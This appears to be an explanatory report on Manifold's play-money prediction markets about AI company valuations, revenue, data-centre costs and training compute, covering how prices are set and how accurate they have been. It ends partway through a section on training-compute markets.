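# Manifold's markets on the AI economy: company valuations, compute, jobs and growth

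## How Manifold turns bets into probabilities

Manifold is a website where people bet play money on questions about the future, and the price of a bet serves as a public estimate of how likely the event is. Austin Chen and the brothers James and Stephen Grugett founded it in December 2021, according to its Wikipedia article, *Manifold (prediction market)*. Its users have opened markets on almost anything, including the economics of artificial intelligence. They bet on what OpenAI or Nvidia will be worth, how much computing power the next models will need, and whether unemployment or growth will jump. How far those prices can be trusted depends on how the site sets them and how accurate earlier prices have been.

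The play money is called mana (Ṁ). A new account starts with Ṁ1,000, and users can buy more. They can't convert mana to cash, according to an April 2026 copy of Manifold's FAQ. Traders play for standing on the site and the satisfaction of being right.

From September 2024 to 28 March 2025, some users could also bet for money. Selected questions had a second market on the same page, which used a redeemable currency called sweepcash. Before the launch, Astral Codex Ten's blog post *Mantic Monday 5/13/24* (2024) described Manifold's growth and revenue as unimpressive and its new "sweepstakes" model as a way to use a loophole in American gambling law. Stephen Grugett, the chief executive, explained the decision to end the experiment in a letter to investors in March 2025. He said that Washington had relaxed its limits on election and sports betting, which helped established exchanges such as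 Kalshi, and that fewer people than hoped had used sweepcash, which also made the site confusing. The remaining team of three planned to make Manifold the leading platform for AI forecasting, using only mana.

### Who asks and who settles

Anyone can open a market. The creator writes the question and its criteria, sets a closing date and pays a fee in mana, all of which becomes the market's liquidity, the stock of mana that others trade against. Once the answer is known, the creator resolves the market by declaring the outcome, which triggers the payouts. Manifold lets creators use their own judgment, and its moderators step in only in exceptional cases. Only moderators and staff can resolve a market N/A, which cancels it and returns the stakes. A price of 70% is therefore the chance that the creator will resolve the market YES based on their reading of the criteria. For a question like "Will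 AI cause a recession?", that can differ noticeably from the chance of the event itself.

A yes/no market has a single price, while a multiple-choice market has one for each answer. The creator of a multiple-choice market decides whether the prices must sum to 100% or the answers are independent, so that several can come true. Numeric markets cover a value within a range. Questions about dates can be multiple-choice. In one Manifold market about which days real-money betting would be open to most American adults, traders bet YES or NO separately on answers such as 1 March 2025. If the answers are instead mutually exclusive periods, such as one for each year, the chance of something happening "by 2028" is the sum of the prices for all the periods up to then, which can be much higher than the price of the leading answer.

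### The automated market maker

Manifold first matches a bet against any limit orders, which are standing offers from other users to trade at a stated price. Any remainder goes to an automated market maker, a program that holds a pool of shares and always quotes a price, so traders don't have to wait for someone to take the other side.

A YES share pays Ṁ1 if the market resolves YES and nothing if it resolves NO. A NO share does the opposite. A pair with one of each is therefore always worth Ṁ1, so the program can turn mana into pairs of shares without risk. *How manipulable are prediction markets?* (Rasooly and Rozzi, 2025) explains the rest of the mechanism. Suppose the pool holds *y* YES shares and *n* NO shares, and someone spends *x* mana on YES.

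1. The program converts the *x* mana into *x* YES shares and *x* NO shares and puts them all in the pool.
2. It then hands the trader *q* YES shares, choosing *q* so that the product of the two holdings returns to its old value: (*y* + *x* − *q*)(*n* + *x*) = *yn*.
3. The new price of YES is the NO holding divided by the total, *n*/(*n* + *y*), using the updated holdings.

Buying YES drains YES shares from the pool, so each further share costs more than the last.

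Manifold's *Guide to Market Types* gives a slightly more general rule for yes/no markets opened since 15 March 2022. These markets hold constant a weighted geometric mean of the two holdings, *y*^*p* × *n*^(1−*p*), where *p* is the starting probability that the creator chose. The price is then *pn*/(*pn* + (1 − *p*)*y*), which reduces to the simple formula above when *p* is one half and equals *p* when the holdings are equal, as in a fresh pool. The guide is old and its fee schedule no longer applies, but the mechanism still seems to be in use. A user's October post, *Manifold should do anything other than throwing away excess shares when liquidity* (2025), describes it as still running yes/no markets, and *Learning Social Influence with Unobserved Attention* (2026) used 76 constant-product markets downloaded from Manifold in April 2026.

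A pool of 100 YES and 100 NO shares gives a price of 50%. A bet of Ṁ50 on YES raises the pool to 150 shares of each. To bring the product of the two share counts back to 10,000, the pool must keep only 66.7 YES shares, so the trader receives 83.3, at an average of Ṁ0.60 each. The new price is 150/216.7, or about 69%. In a pool ten times larger, the same Ṁ50 buys 97.6 shares and moves the price only to about 52%. Moving the smaller pool from 50% to 90% would take a bet of Ṁ200, a fifth of what every new account gets free.

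In principle, other traders undo such a push because they can profit from correcting a wrong price. Rasooly and Rozzi tested this on 817 Manifold markets. They randomly assigned each market to a YES bet large enough to raise the price by five percentage points, a NO bet large enough to lower it by five, or no bet. They then recorded prices hourly for 30 days and once more after 60. Traders reversed part of the shock, mostly in the first week, but the rest was still visible at 60 days. The shock faded more in markets with more traders and more activity, and in those where another platform hosted the same question, which gave traders another price to compare. A five-point gap between two quiet markets may therefore reflect only one person's bet from weeks earlier.

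Manifold's *Will any frontier-class model training run be announced with >$1B total compute* is a market on whether, by the end of 2026, an AI laboratory will disclose, or credible sources will report, a single training run with a computing cost above $1 billion. Its careful criteria name the acceptable evidence, including estimates by the research group Epoch AI, and exclude the cost of whole research programmes. A snapshot (a stored copy of the page) from May 2026 shows a price of 55%, liquidity of Ṁ100 and no traders. Under the pricing rule, a market with no trades shows the probability its creator entered, so the 55% did not reflect any trading, although the description states that "Probabilities reflect community trading". One Ṁ50 bet on YES would have raised the price to about 72%.

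### Why distant questions stall short of 0 and 100

Some distortions persist even in markets with ample liquidity and many traders. Suppose a trader is certain that a YES share priced at Ṁ0.92 will pay out Ṁ1 in three years. The gain is 8.7% in total, or about 2.8% a year. A mispriced question that resolves next month could return as much in weeks, so few people tie up mana to correct the longer-term price. The same applies to low prices, since pushing an 8% price towards zero means buying NO shares at Ṁ0.92. A small percentage on a remote event may therefore be the point at which traders no longer found it worthwhile to correct the price.

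The problem also occurs in real-money markets. *Prediction Markets Are Structurally Inaccurate When Forecasting Democratic Decline* describes Lionel Page and Robert Clemen's study of 1,787 markets on Intrade, a real-money exchange. More than 100 days before expiry, likely events were underpriced and unlikely ones overpriced, by 4.7 to 10.9 percentage points.

Manifold has tried two remedies, loans and interest. An older version of its FAQ describes a daily loan of 2% of a user's outstanding stakes, meant to make it worthwhile to bet on questions months or years away. In January 2026 the company added interest of 5% a year on open positions, then withdrew it because, according to Manifold's *New financial system* (2026), users had been creating fake markets to collect the payments. The April 2026 FAQ lists a free daily loan of 1 to 3% of the value of a user's positions, plus "margin" loans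 for paying members at 0.03% a day. The margin rate compounds to about 11.6% a year, which is too high to make borrowing worthwhile for a 2.8% return.

*Problems with Manifold's Loan System*, an essay that favours interest over free loans, calculates the value of a fair Ṁ100 coin-flip bet lasting one week to a trader who values mana 1% less for each day of delay. Without loans, the bet is worth −Ṁ6.8. A free daily loan of 1% of the remaining stake raises that to −Ṁ6.6, and daily interest of 1% would raise it to −Ṁ0.07. The essay is right that a loan can never fully compensate for delay unless it covers the whole stake at once, but loans help least on short bets like this one. At the same 1% a day, a trader has 63% of the stake back after 100 days and 97% after a year, which removes most of the loss from delay on a three-year bet.

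However, a free user's total loans cannot exceed the user's equity (the value of open positions minus existing loans), and the people most willing to hold long positions are the ones who reach that limit. One of them, commenting on the January changes, had borrowed about Ṁ126,000 against a net worth of Ṁ121,000 and had no mana left to bet on a three-year market where they saw a return above 5%. Markets with ten or fewer traders do not qualify for loans. The distortion is therefore probably smaller than one would infer from the 2.8% alone, and worst in thinly traded long-range questions, where other corrections are also weakest.

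### The accuracy record

Two measures recur in the evidence, calibration and the Brier score. Markets are well calibrated if, for example, events priced at 60% happen about 60% of the time. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better, and always forecasting 50% scores 0.25.

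Manifold's *Calibration* page showed a Brier score of 0.173 in March 2026, based on a sample of 91,000 trades on resolved yes/no questions with at least 15 traders. Because the score is calculated from trades, periods of heavy trading count for more. The company also reports that calibration stops improving once a market has somewhere between 10 and 20 traders. Rasooly and Rozzi, who had no stake in the site, judged its markets remarkably well calibrated.

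*Are Manifold prediction markets well-calibrated?*, an independent analysis posted in 2026, reports less favorable results. It examines resolved yes/no markets that lasted at least a week and drew at least three traders, using prices from three days after opening, the midpoint, and three days before resolution. Early prices were too high by about 8 percentage points on average, midpoint prices by 6, and late prices by 1. Some of this bias comes from a group of 6,082 markets on users' New Year's resolutions, which users rarely kept.

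This is also the only source here that separates AI and economic questions. It uses a skill score, where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than always predicting the share of markets on that topic that resolved YES.

| Topic | Resolved markets | 3 days after opening | Midpoint | 3 days before resolution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US politics | 6,146 | 0.25 | 0.38 | 0.67 |
| AI | 4,215 | 0.17 | 0.31 | 0.64 |
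| Technical AI timelines | 962 | 0.16 | 0.30 | 0.63 |
| Economics | 3,099 | 0.15 | 0.30 | 0.59 |
| Finance | 1,367 | 0.18 | 0.30 | 0.51 |

Markets on AI and economics seem to perform similarly, and both do worse than politics markets early on. For markets that took a year or more to resolve, the early price held almost no information beyond the base rate. These figures need caution because the author had filtered markets by their eventual lifespan and number of traders, which nobody could have known when the forecasts were made. After a reader pointed this out, the author could not find a clean fix and withdrew the post. I expect a better method would still show that prices carry little information early and much more late, though the exact figures may change.

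Comparisons between platforms mostly put Manifold a little behind. It is usually compared with Metaculus, a site where people submit probabilities for points and place no bets. *Predictive Performance on Metaculus vs. Manifold Markets*, by an author who had worked at Metaculus, took 64 questions that both sites hosted and found mean Brier scores of 0.084 for Metaculus and 0.107 for Manifold. The sample was small and not random. Manifold also ranked low in a larger comparison, *Calibration City*, in which a pseudonymous developer, wasabipesto, reported in 2025 on 931 matched markets across Kalshi, Manifold, Metaculus and Polymarket, a real-money exchange. Austin Chen, Manifold's co-founder, said he was "slightly peeved" at the ranking. Kalshi led by a few percent, but no platform did best on every topic.

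Elections provide mixed evidence on whether betting real money makes forecasts more accurate. Astral Codex Ten's *Congrats To Polymarket, But I Still Think They Were Mispriced* recounts that in 2022 every forecaster without money at stake beat every real-money market. In 2024, Manifold gave Donald Trump, the eventual winner, about a 50% chance of winning the presidency and Polymarket gave him about 60%, but one election can't show which probability was more accurate. In 2025, an undergraduate who set out to compare the two sites on at least 150 matched questions described a more telling weakness on Manifold: some of its markets had attracted little attention and stayed mispriced for some time while Polymarket's price moved.

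None of this transfers easily to a question about 2030. *Decomposing Crowd Wisdom* (2026), a study of Kalshi and Polymarket, found that calibration varies with the subject and the time left to run, so a good average can hide a poor record on one kind of question. Ryan Kidd, who gave $2,000 to wasabipesto's project, warned that closed, short-range markets might poorly represent the long-range AI questions that interested him most, and wasabipesto agreed. Results on short questions can show that Manifold's traders read criteria properly, react to news and do not routinely assign 90% to events with a 60% chance, but not whether they can judge an economy several years out. Manifold was founded in December 2021, so it has barely had time to settle a five-year question.

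The long-term questions that have already resolved are also a skewed sample. A market on whether something will happen before 2030 can resolve YES in 2026, but it usually cannot resolve NO until the deadline passes, so YES results are overrepresented until then. Many AI questions depend on the same few facts, such as how fast models improve and how long investors keep paying for data centres, so a hundred resolved markets that all depended on one boom provide much less evidence than a hundred independent ones.

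## What traders thought Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic were worth

Company values are a good test of Manifold's prices because they eventually appear in a funding announcement or on a stock exchange. Nvidia designs the chips that run most AI models, and its shares trade publicly. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, were both private at the start of 2026.

A private company's official value changes only when it sells new shares in a funding round, because it has no daily share price. The usual headline figure is the post-money valuation, which is the price of a new share times the total number of shares, including the new ones. When Anthropic raised $65 billion at a valuation of $965 billion in May 2026, the new investors bought about 7% of the company, and the price they paid set the official value of the other 93%.

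### Anthropic against OpenAI

As of early March 2026, the latest funding rounds valued Anthropic at $380 billion and OpenAI at $840 billion. By May, Manifold's market *Will Anthropic surpass OpenAI valuation in 2026?* had attracted 277 traders and Ṁ150,000 in bets, a large turnout for the site.

Traders put the chance at 19% on 1 February. Anthropic announced its $380 billion round on 12 February, with a revenue run rate (recent revenue scaled up to a full year) of $14 billion, and by 23 February the price was 32%. On Manifold the price was 38% on 7 March and 36% the next day. The programmer Simon Willison (2026), who collected Anthropic's run-rate statements, quotes one from 6 April that gives a figure above $30 billion, up from about $9 billion at the end of 2025. By 19 April the price had reached 60%. Ten days later TechCrunch reported a $50 billion round at a $900 billion valuation, and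 the price was 80% in a May snapshot. Some of these snapshots are weeks apart, so prices can be matched to news only loosely, but each large rise followed good news for Anthropic.

The case for YES was mostly extrapolation. The trader JoshYou, apparently Josh You of Epoch AI, said he was only "observing their revenue double in two months". By early March he had also predicted, half joking, a private round at $1 trillion in late spring or summer and a listing at $2 trillion around the end of the year. Both guesses turned out close. His main opponent, bens, offered Ṁ5,000 on NO at 36% and later wondered in the comments why he had done it. Another sceptic thought that Anthropic "has code" but that ChatGPT's momentum with ordinary users counted for more. That was a reasonable point about the two businesses, but it mattered less here because the question depended on the next funding round.

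An automated trader made a different mistake. It sold its YES shares at 65% in the spring, arguing that public funding news did not justify the market's 78%. It said a confirmed "Series F" might change its estimate, although Anthropic had already completed its Series G in February.

The creator's resolution rule helped the YES side. The user bens objected that valuations change only at funding rounds, so a company that had not raised money for six months might be worth far more than its last official figure. The creator answered that the market would resolve YES as soon as Anthropic announced a higher post-money valuation, even if investors privately considered OpenAI more valuable, and even if OpenAI regained the lead before December. The price was therefore the probability of an announcement, which is easier to check than the companies' relative worth but is an imperfect measure of it.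 Accrue's *Anthropic valued higher than OpenAI in 2026?*, a copy of the equivalent Polymarket question, has a similar rule with a stricter standard of proof, requiring a completed round confirmed by the company or by an "overwhelming consensus of credible reporting".

On 28 May, Anthropic announced a funding round that valued it at $965 billion, more than the $840 billion the market's creator had given for OpenAI. Under the rule, the market should therefore have resolved YES about seven months before its deadline. The resolution is inferred from the rule because the May snapshot was taken before the announcement, when the market was still open. A trader who bought YES at 36% in March would have nearly tripled their stake in under three months.

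Other Manifold markets on the same rivalry were sometimes inconsistent with this one. On 19 April traders gave OpenAI only a 20% chance of being the more valuable company on 1 June, which implies roughly 80% for Anthropic. Yet they gave Anthropic only a 60% chance of overtaking OpenAI at any point in 2026, which includes 1 June. Both probabilities can be right only if the markets measured value differently, for example if one counted trading in private shares.

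### How much Anthropic would be worth

Anthropic filed confidentially for an initial public offering (IPO) on 1 June, according to Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026). It listed on 19 November. ABC News' *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (2026) gives an offer price of $83 a share, implying a company value of about $1.5 trillion. The shares opened at $111.50, which valued the company at $2.01 trillion, and closed at $97.17, which valued it at roughly $1.75 trillion.

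Traders in Manifold's *What will be the valuation of Anthropic in 2026?* bet on the company's value at the end of the year, measured by its stock-market value if it has listed. The table gives the probability of each range, with the lowest four combined.

| Value at end of 2026 | Earlier in 2025 | December 2025 | 23 February 2026 | 9 March 2026 | 19 April 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below $200 billion | 18% | 12% | 5% | 6% | 6% |
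| $200–400 billion | 21% | 15% | 7% | 12% | 3% |
| $400–800 billion | 33% | 44% | 24% | 22% | 17% |
| $0.8–1.6 trillion | 22% | 22% | 45% | 41% | 45% |
| $1.6–3.2 trillion | 4% | 5% | 17% | 15% | 23% |
| Above $3.2 trillion | 1% | 2% | 1% | 4% | 7% |

The first-day close falls in the $1.6–3.2 trillion range, to which traders gave 5% in December 2025 and 23% in April. The offer price falls in the range below, to which they gave 22% and 45%. The boundary is about $89 a share, so a 9% fall from the first-day close would be enough to change the winning answer before the market closes on 31 December. Both ranges are above $800 billion, and the combined probability traders gave to a value that high rose from 29% in December to 75% in April, with most of the rise coming by 23 February. Only three new traders joined Manifold's market between then and 19 April, so the later movements may reflect a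 few people's opinions.

A separate market, Manifold's *At what valuation will Anthropic IPO?*, resolves according to the listing price. On 1 February its 20 traders gave 16% to the $1.3–2.1 trillion range, which contains the valuations at both the offer price and the opening trade. They thought $0.8–1.3 trillion (28%) and $500–800 billion (27%) more likely. The 16% was low but understandable, since investors valued the company at $380 billion less than two weeks later. In December 2025, when the market had only five traders, they gave the same range 14%.

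Traders also expected the listing to come later than it did. The forecast date on Manifold's market was August 2027 in a 2025 snapshot and March 2027 in early 2026. These dates are probably averages over all the possibilities, so a small chance of a very late listing would make them months later.

By late spring the error had reversed. On 7 May Manifold's *Anthropic highest valuation by end of September 2026* showed an 85% chance that Anthropic's official value would reach $1 trillion by 30 September, and a 57% chance that it would reach $1.5 trillion. The funding round three weeks later valued the company at $965 billion, and its listing came seven weeks after the deadline. Only four people had traded, so this is weak evidence about Manifold's users. Manifold's *Anthropic highest valuation by end of June 2026*, which had 24 traders, showed a 26% chance of $1 trillion on 22 June, which was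 on the right side of 50%. Even in that market, one trader had to warn another that prices in secondary markets, where existing investors sell shares to each other, did not count.

People with money at stake also expected Anthropic to list earlier than it did. Gerut (2026) wrote in Fortune in August that several of the company's backers expected an October listing at $2 trillion or more. On 6 September Polymarket's traders put an 88.5% chance on a listing by 31 October and about 60% on a first-day value of at least $2 trillion, according to *Anthropic IPO Preview* (2026). Anthropic listed in November and closed below $2 trillion. One miss at 88.5% proves little about Polymarket, and comparing its prices with Manifold's from February would be unfair because Polymarket's traders had seven more months of news.

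Manifold's market *1. Anthropic will go public. OpenAI will not* copies a prediction for 2026 by the Forbes writer Rob Toews. Its probability fell from 30% on 1 February to 17% on 7 March. Anthropic has since become the first major AI laboratory to go public, so the prediction will come true if OpenAI stays private until the end of the year. The market will resolve according to Toews's own verdict, even if its creator or traders disagree.

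### Nvidia, where a price already existed

Anyone can look up what investors think Nvidia is worth, so a play-money market adds less information. In December 2024, Manifold's *Will NVIDIA's market capitalization reach $10 trillion before 2025?* stood at 1%, with 17 traders. Market capitalization is the share price multiplied by the number of shares. Nvidia's had been approaching $3.5 trillion in October, so it would have had to nearly triple within weeks.

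The more popular market, *Will Nvidia be the largest company in the world by market cap*, drew 310 traders on Manifold and resolved NO at the end of 2024. Much of the discussion was about how to calculate Nvidia's market cap. After a ten-for-one stock split, one trader multiplied the new share price by the old number of shares, which gave a tenth of the company's actual value. Others used its filings to correct the figure.

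Manifold's *What will Nvidia's market capitalisation be on December 31st, 2025?* shows how closely such prices follow the stock. In May 2025, when the market had six traders and Ṁ107 in bets, the eventual winning range of $4–5.5 trillion stood at 14%, and $2.5–4 trillion stood at 58%. The winning range rose to 68% by October and 94% in December. Nvidia ended the year near $4.5 trillion. The market resolved on 10 January 2026, after a user said the creator seemed inactive and asked the moderators to step in. The most successful trader made Ṁ44, so nobody had much reason to do careful research.

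Options are an alternative to Manifold's markets, with far more money at stake. A call option is the right to buy a share at a fixed price (the strike) on or before a given date. Suppose a call on Nvidia with a strike of $165 costs $2 more than one with a strike of $170 and the same expiry. Buying the first and selling the second costs $2, and the position is worth $5 at expiry if the share ends above $170 and nothing if it ends below $165. This implies about a 40% chance that the share ends above that region. With roughly 24 billion Nvidia shares outstanding, a $4 trillion valuation corresponds to about $166 a share, so options can price nearly the same question as Manifold's range. Option prices are not pure forecasts, because investors pay extra for protection against losses, but thousands of professionals trade on mispricing and so correct it.

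A play-money market adds more when the answer to its question can't be inferred from the price of a single security. Nvidia option prices alone can't show whether it will be the world's largest company, because that also depends on how its rivals' shares move with its own. Options were even less useful for Anthropic, which had no listed shares before November 2026.

Nvidia's fall in 2026 surprised real-money traders too. Its value peaked at about $5.88 trillion and had fallen to $4.31 trillion on 9 November, according to IANS's *Nvidia loses $1.57 trillion in market value amid AI growth fears* (2026). By the day of Anthropic's listing, it was $3.6 trillion, nearly 40% below the peak, according to ABC News. MarketWatch's *Nvidia's stock clinches a stretch of weekly losses not seen since 2008* (2026) counted seven losing weeks in a row to 20 November, so the slide began in early October. It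 attributes the slide mainly to the resignation of the chief executive, Jensen Huang, and a board investigation into his conduct.

In August, traders on Polymarket's *Nvidia’s Market Cap end of 2026?* gave Nvidia a 10% chance of being worth less than $4 trillion and a 20% chance of being worth $6.5 trillion or more. They had bet only $3,549 in total, so the prices may not have been well informed, even with real money at stake. Traders on Manifold's *Which of the 7 current largest companies by market cap* had a much easier question. In March they gave Nvidia a 93% chance of staying in the top seven to the end of the year. That still looks safe, because even after the fall ABC News listed Nvidia just behind Apple and Microsoft.

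### Revenue, and who reports it

Nvidia's sales kept growing as its shares fell. EconoTimes' *Nvidia Shares Lose 26% Through Nov. 28 as Market Reassesses Valuation* (2026) reports that quarterly revenue rose 103% from a year earlier. Anthropic's valuation followed its revenue more closely. The May round valued the company at 20.5 times its revenue run rate at the time, and the November offer price was about 19 times the $80 billion run rate that *Anthropic*, a profile by the research firm Sacra, estimates for the end of October. Someone who had forecast Anthropic's revenue correctly would also have come close on its valuation.

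In November 2025, the nine traders in Manifold's *Anthropic Revenue in 2026* gave an 84% chance that the company's revenue for the calendar year would be below $35 billion. Sacra's summary of Anthropic's listing documents puts revenue at $4.7 billion in the first quarter, $11.6 billion in the second and $17.0 billion in the third, or about $33 billion in nine months. If the fourth quarter only matches the third, the total for the year will be just above $50 billion. That is higher than every numbered range in the market and would fall under "Other", which stood at 4%.

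Traders were also unsure whether Anthropic's run rate would overtake OpenAI's. Manifold's *Will Anthropic’s revenue run rate overtake OpenAI’s in 2026* stood at 45% in March, with 14 traders. Later figures suggest the two were already nearly level by the end of that month. By August, *An update on AI’s most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) put OpenAI at over $40 billion and cited reports of $65 billion for Anthropic by the end of July. It adds that when a customer buys access through a cloud provider, Anthropic books the full payment and OpenAI only its own share, which makes Anthropic look larger by comparison. The market's criteria rely on publicly reported figures and don't adjust for this difference.

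By summer, traders were extrapolating from Anthropic's fastest months. The probability on Manifold's *Anthropic 60B revenue annual run rate on July 6, 2026?* rose from 25% on 19 April to 77% on 22 June. If no report gives a figure for that day, the rules call for interpolating between the reports before and after it, assuming constant percentage growth. An automated trader calculated that revenue had grown 0.87% a day between the $30 billion and $47 billion announcements. At that rate it would reach $65.8 billion on 6 July, while growth of 0.63% a day would be enough to reach $60 billion.

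Anthropic seems to have fallen short of even that. If it had $47 billion on 28 May and $65 billion on 31 July, it grew about 0.5% a day, and the rule gives roughly $57 billion for 6 July. Dating the first figure to 1 May instead raises the result only to $59.5 billion. The market should therefore have resolved NO, unless a report nearer the date gave a higher figure.

Many of these questions depended on somebody publishing a number in time. On 22 June, Manifold's *Anthropic highest annualized revenue run rate by end of June 2026* showed a 90% chance of a reported $50 billion by the end of the month. *Will Anthropic reach 50 billion in ARR by the end of June?*, a nearly identical Manifold market, stood at 62%. A trader could have bought YES at 62% and NO at 90% for a total of Ṁ0.72 a pair, and collected Ṁ1 within nine days as long as both markets resolved the same way. Nobody had made the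 large bets that would soon have closed the gap. One trader in the 62% market said the main uncertainty was when the next revenue report would appear.

The creator of the 90% market began to resolve some thresholds using a $44 billion figure from the research firm SemiAnalysis. JoshYou objected that the figure was an analyst's estimate, which the rules excluded, and the creator agreed and reversed the decision. Another user remained unsure whether SemiAnalysis had a source inside the company.

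Traders were also optimistic about Anthropic's revenue going into autumn. On 22 June, Manifold's *Anthropic highest annualized revenue run rate by end of September 2026* had traders giving an 80% chance to $65 billion, which Anthropic reached in July, but also 56% to $80 billion and 50% to $90 billion. Sacra estimates that the company did not reach $80 billion until the end of October. The quarterly accounts also show slowing growth, with revenue up 47% in the third quarter after rising 144% in the second. Third-quarter revenue multiplied by four is $68 billion, close to the run rate reported for July.

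On 19 April traders gave a 53% chance that Anthropic would end the year with a run rate under $90 billion. This was one of the more cautious prices, and it may turn out to be the best. The run rate grew by about 7% a month from July to October, and two more months at that pace would bring it to about $92 billion.

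## Training compute and data centres: forecasts that are hard to settle

Anthropic's revenue became public because listed companies must publish accounts. No such rule requires laboratories to disclose how much computing they used to train a model, and most don't. Manifold's users still bet on how much the largest training cluster (a set of networked computers working on the same model) will be worth. They also bet on training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, which researchers count in FLOP (floating-point operations).

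### A $100 billion cluster, then a $1 trillion one

In June 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner, who had worked at OpenAI, published a series of essays called *Situational Awareness*. He estimated that the largest training clusters would cost hundreds of billions of dollars around 2028 and more than $1 trillion around 2030. Two Manifold markets with matching rules, *$100B AI training cluster before 2029?* and *$1T AI training cluster before 2031?*, test these claims.

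The computers must be networked together and training one model, but they don't have to synchronize their copies of the model at every step. The total value includes the building, cooling and networking, but not the power plant. The creator measures this value in the dollars of the day, after "reasonable depreciation", so old chips that once cost $100 billion would not qualify.

The $100 billion market stood at 82% in April 2025, with 43 traders, and at 83% that July. A single Ṁ500 bet had earlier moved the price from 68% to 79%. The $1 trillion market stood at 63% in September 2024 and at 58% in November 2025, when it had 25 traders.

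Epoch AI tracks the construction these markets depend on, using satellite images, permits and company filings. According to its *Methodology*, its analysts often start from the cooling equipment outside a building. They work out how much heat it can remove and infer from that the electrical capacity of the computers inside, known as IT power. They then assume a cost of $38 billion per gigawatt, with $26 billion for servers and networking and $12 billion for land, buildings and utilities. The table applies that rate to Epoch AI's figures for late November 2026 and to the planned sizes in its *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026*.

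| Site | IT power now | Approximate cost now | Planned IT power | Approximate cost when complete |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus 2 (SpaceXAI) | 1,246 MW | $47 billion | 1,531 MW in 2027 | $58 billion |
| New Carlisle (Amazon, for Anthropic) | 1,037 MW | $39 billion | 1,925 MW in 2028 | $73 billion |
| Fairwater Wisconsin (Microsoft) | 369 MW | $14 billion | 2,263 MW in 2028 | $86 billion |

No site on Epoch's list is due to reach $100 billion on its own. Fairwater Wisconsin comes closest. In November 2025, Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* forecast that it would pass $100 billion, but by July 2026 Epoch AI's *Microsoft Fairwater Wisconsin* had lowered the projection to $85.7 billion. Epoch lists only sites where construction has started, and a large one takes about two years to build, so a bigger one could still be built by the end of 2028. *Trends in AI Supercomputers*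 (2025) found that the hardware cost of the leading systems had doubled every year. At that pace, a successor to Colossus 2 would pass $100 billion in early 2028.

The market could also resolve YES if linked sites are counted together. The Wisconsin site belongs to a Microsoft project called AI WAN (the letters usually stand for "wide area network"), and Epoch AI's *Microsoft Fairwater Atlanta* values a sister site at $24.1 billion. The two would be worth about $110 billion in mid-2028 if priced as new, but some of the servers would be two years old by then. Writing servers off evenly over five years would lower the total by about $14 billion, to $96 billion, so the result could depend on which accounting method the creator chooses. Epoch's margin of error is wider than that gap, as its IT power estimates fall within a factor of 1.4 of the true figure about 80% of the time.

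On size alone, 83% was a reasonable probability. It is harder to show that all the machines were training one model. Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* lists three users of that site, SpaceXAI, Anthropic and the coding company Cursor, and how much of a data centre each customer rents is often secret. A $150 billion site could open in 2028 and the creator might still not have enough evidence to resolve the market.

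Announced spending doesn't settle questions about a single cluster or training run. OpenAI's Stargate programme, for example, covers seven American sites. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate* reports that SoftBank will own the hardware at two of them and Oracle at the other five, so the programme's total isn't the value of one cluster. Laboratories also spend heavily on experiments and on running finished models for customers. Epoch AI's *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* reports that most R&D compute spending goes to work other than final training runs.

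### How large is a trillion dollars of computers?

At $38 billion per gigawatt, a $1 trillion cluster would need about 26 gigawatts of IT power. The 99 data centres that Epoch tracks have 15.7 gigawatts in total, which would cost roughly $600 billion new. Epoch estimates that they hold 46% of the world's AI computing capacity, with a range of 30% to 79%. For the market to resolve YES, one model would have to be trained on the equivalent of about three-quarters of all the AI computers now running.

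That is less far-fetched than it sounds. If the cost of the largest site doubled every year from Colossus 2's $47 billion, it would reach about $800 billion by the end of 2030. The same growth rate from Fairwater Wisconsin's planned cost in 2028 would give about $530 billion. In either case, several linked sites could make up the shortfall.

One trader asked whether Google would qualify if it had spent $1 trillion on its own chips and trained a model across several data centres. The market's creator said yes, provided the machines were networked, training one model and still worth $1 trillion after depreciation. The trader found that fair but doubted that anyone could get an accurate account of Google's hardware in 2030. Another trader expected extra computing to stop improving models long before anyone spent that much.

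Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) offers the fairest comparison with expert opinion. Its median scenario includes a $200 billion cluster by 2030, and a $1 trillion cluster appears only in its "aggressive" scenario, which the report treats as a plausible extreme. These figures cover only hardware. Adding buildings at Epoch's usual ratio raises the median to about $290 billion, still far below the amount that Manifold's traders gave better than even odds.

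The traders were probably too optimistic, but the low end of Epoch's scenarios now looks too low. The "conservative" scenario assumes investment levels off at $30 billion of hardware by 2030. Colossus 2 already contains about $32 billion of servers and networking, although it is unclear whether any single training run has used all of it.

### Betting on the number of operations

The largest known training run, for SpaceXAI's Grok 4, took about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP (a 5 followed by 26 zeros), according to a July 2026 copy of Epoch AI's research summary. Training compute for frontier language models has grown roughly fivefold a year since 2020, according to the same summary.

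In June 2025 the 17 traders in Manifold's *How much compute will be used to train GPT-5?* gave a 60% chance to more than 4.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. One of them reasoned that Epoch had put Grok 3, released that February, at 4.6 × 10²⁶ FLOP and that compute was doubling about every five months, so a model released in the summer should use around 10²⁷.

OpenAI released GPT-5 in August, and it broke the trend. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) argues that new methods had changed which stage of training was the best use of compute. Most earlier models used about 100 times more compute for pre-training, in which a model learns to predict huge amounts of text, than for the later stage, post-training. Reasoning techniques then made extra post-training so effective that a developer could cut pre-training roughly tenfold and get the same performance. Under pressure from competitors,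 OpenAI applied these techniques to a smaller model instead of waiting to do so at GPT-4.5's scale. Since Epoch thinks GPT-4.5 took slightly less compute to train than Grok 4, GPT-5 probably fell below 4.5 × 10²⁶, an outcome to which the traders had given only a 39% chance.

Another market, on whether any model would be trained with more than 10²⁸ FLOP before 2026, stood at 9% in April 2025. Fivefold annual growth from Grok 3 would have given about 2 × 10²⁷ FLOP by the deadline, a fifth of the threshold, and Grok 4 used a twentieth of the threshold. *Model size scaling in 2023-2031*, posted on the forum LessWrong, forecasts that leading models will reach 2 × 10²⁸ FLOP only in 2028. The 9% was too high, though a NO bet would have tied up mana for more than eight months to earn about 10%.

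### A worked median

Manifold's *How much FLOP will be used to train the best language model* was about the best model with freely downloadable weights on 1 July 2025. The April 2025 prices were as follows.

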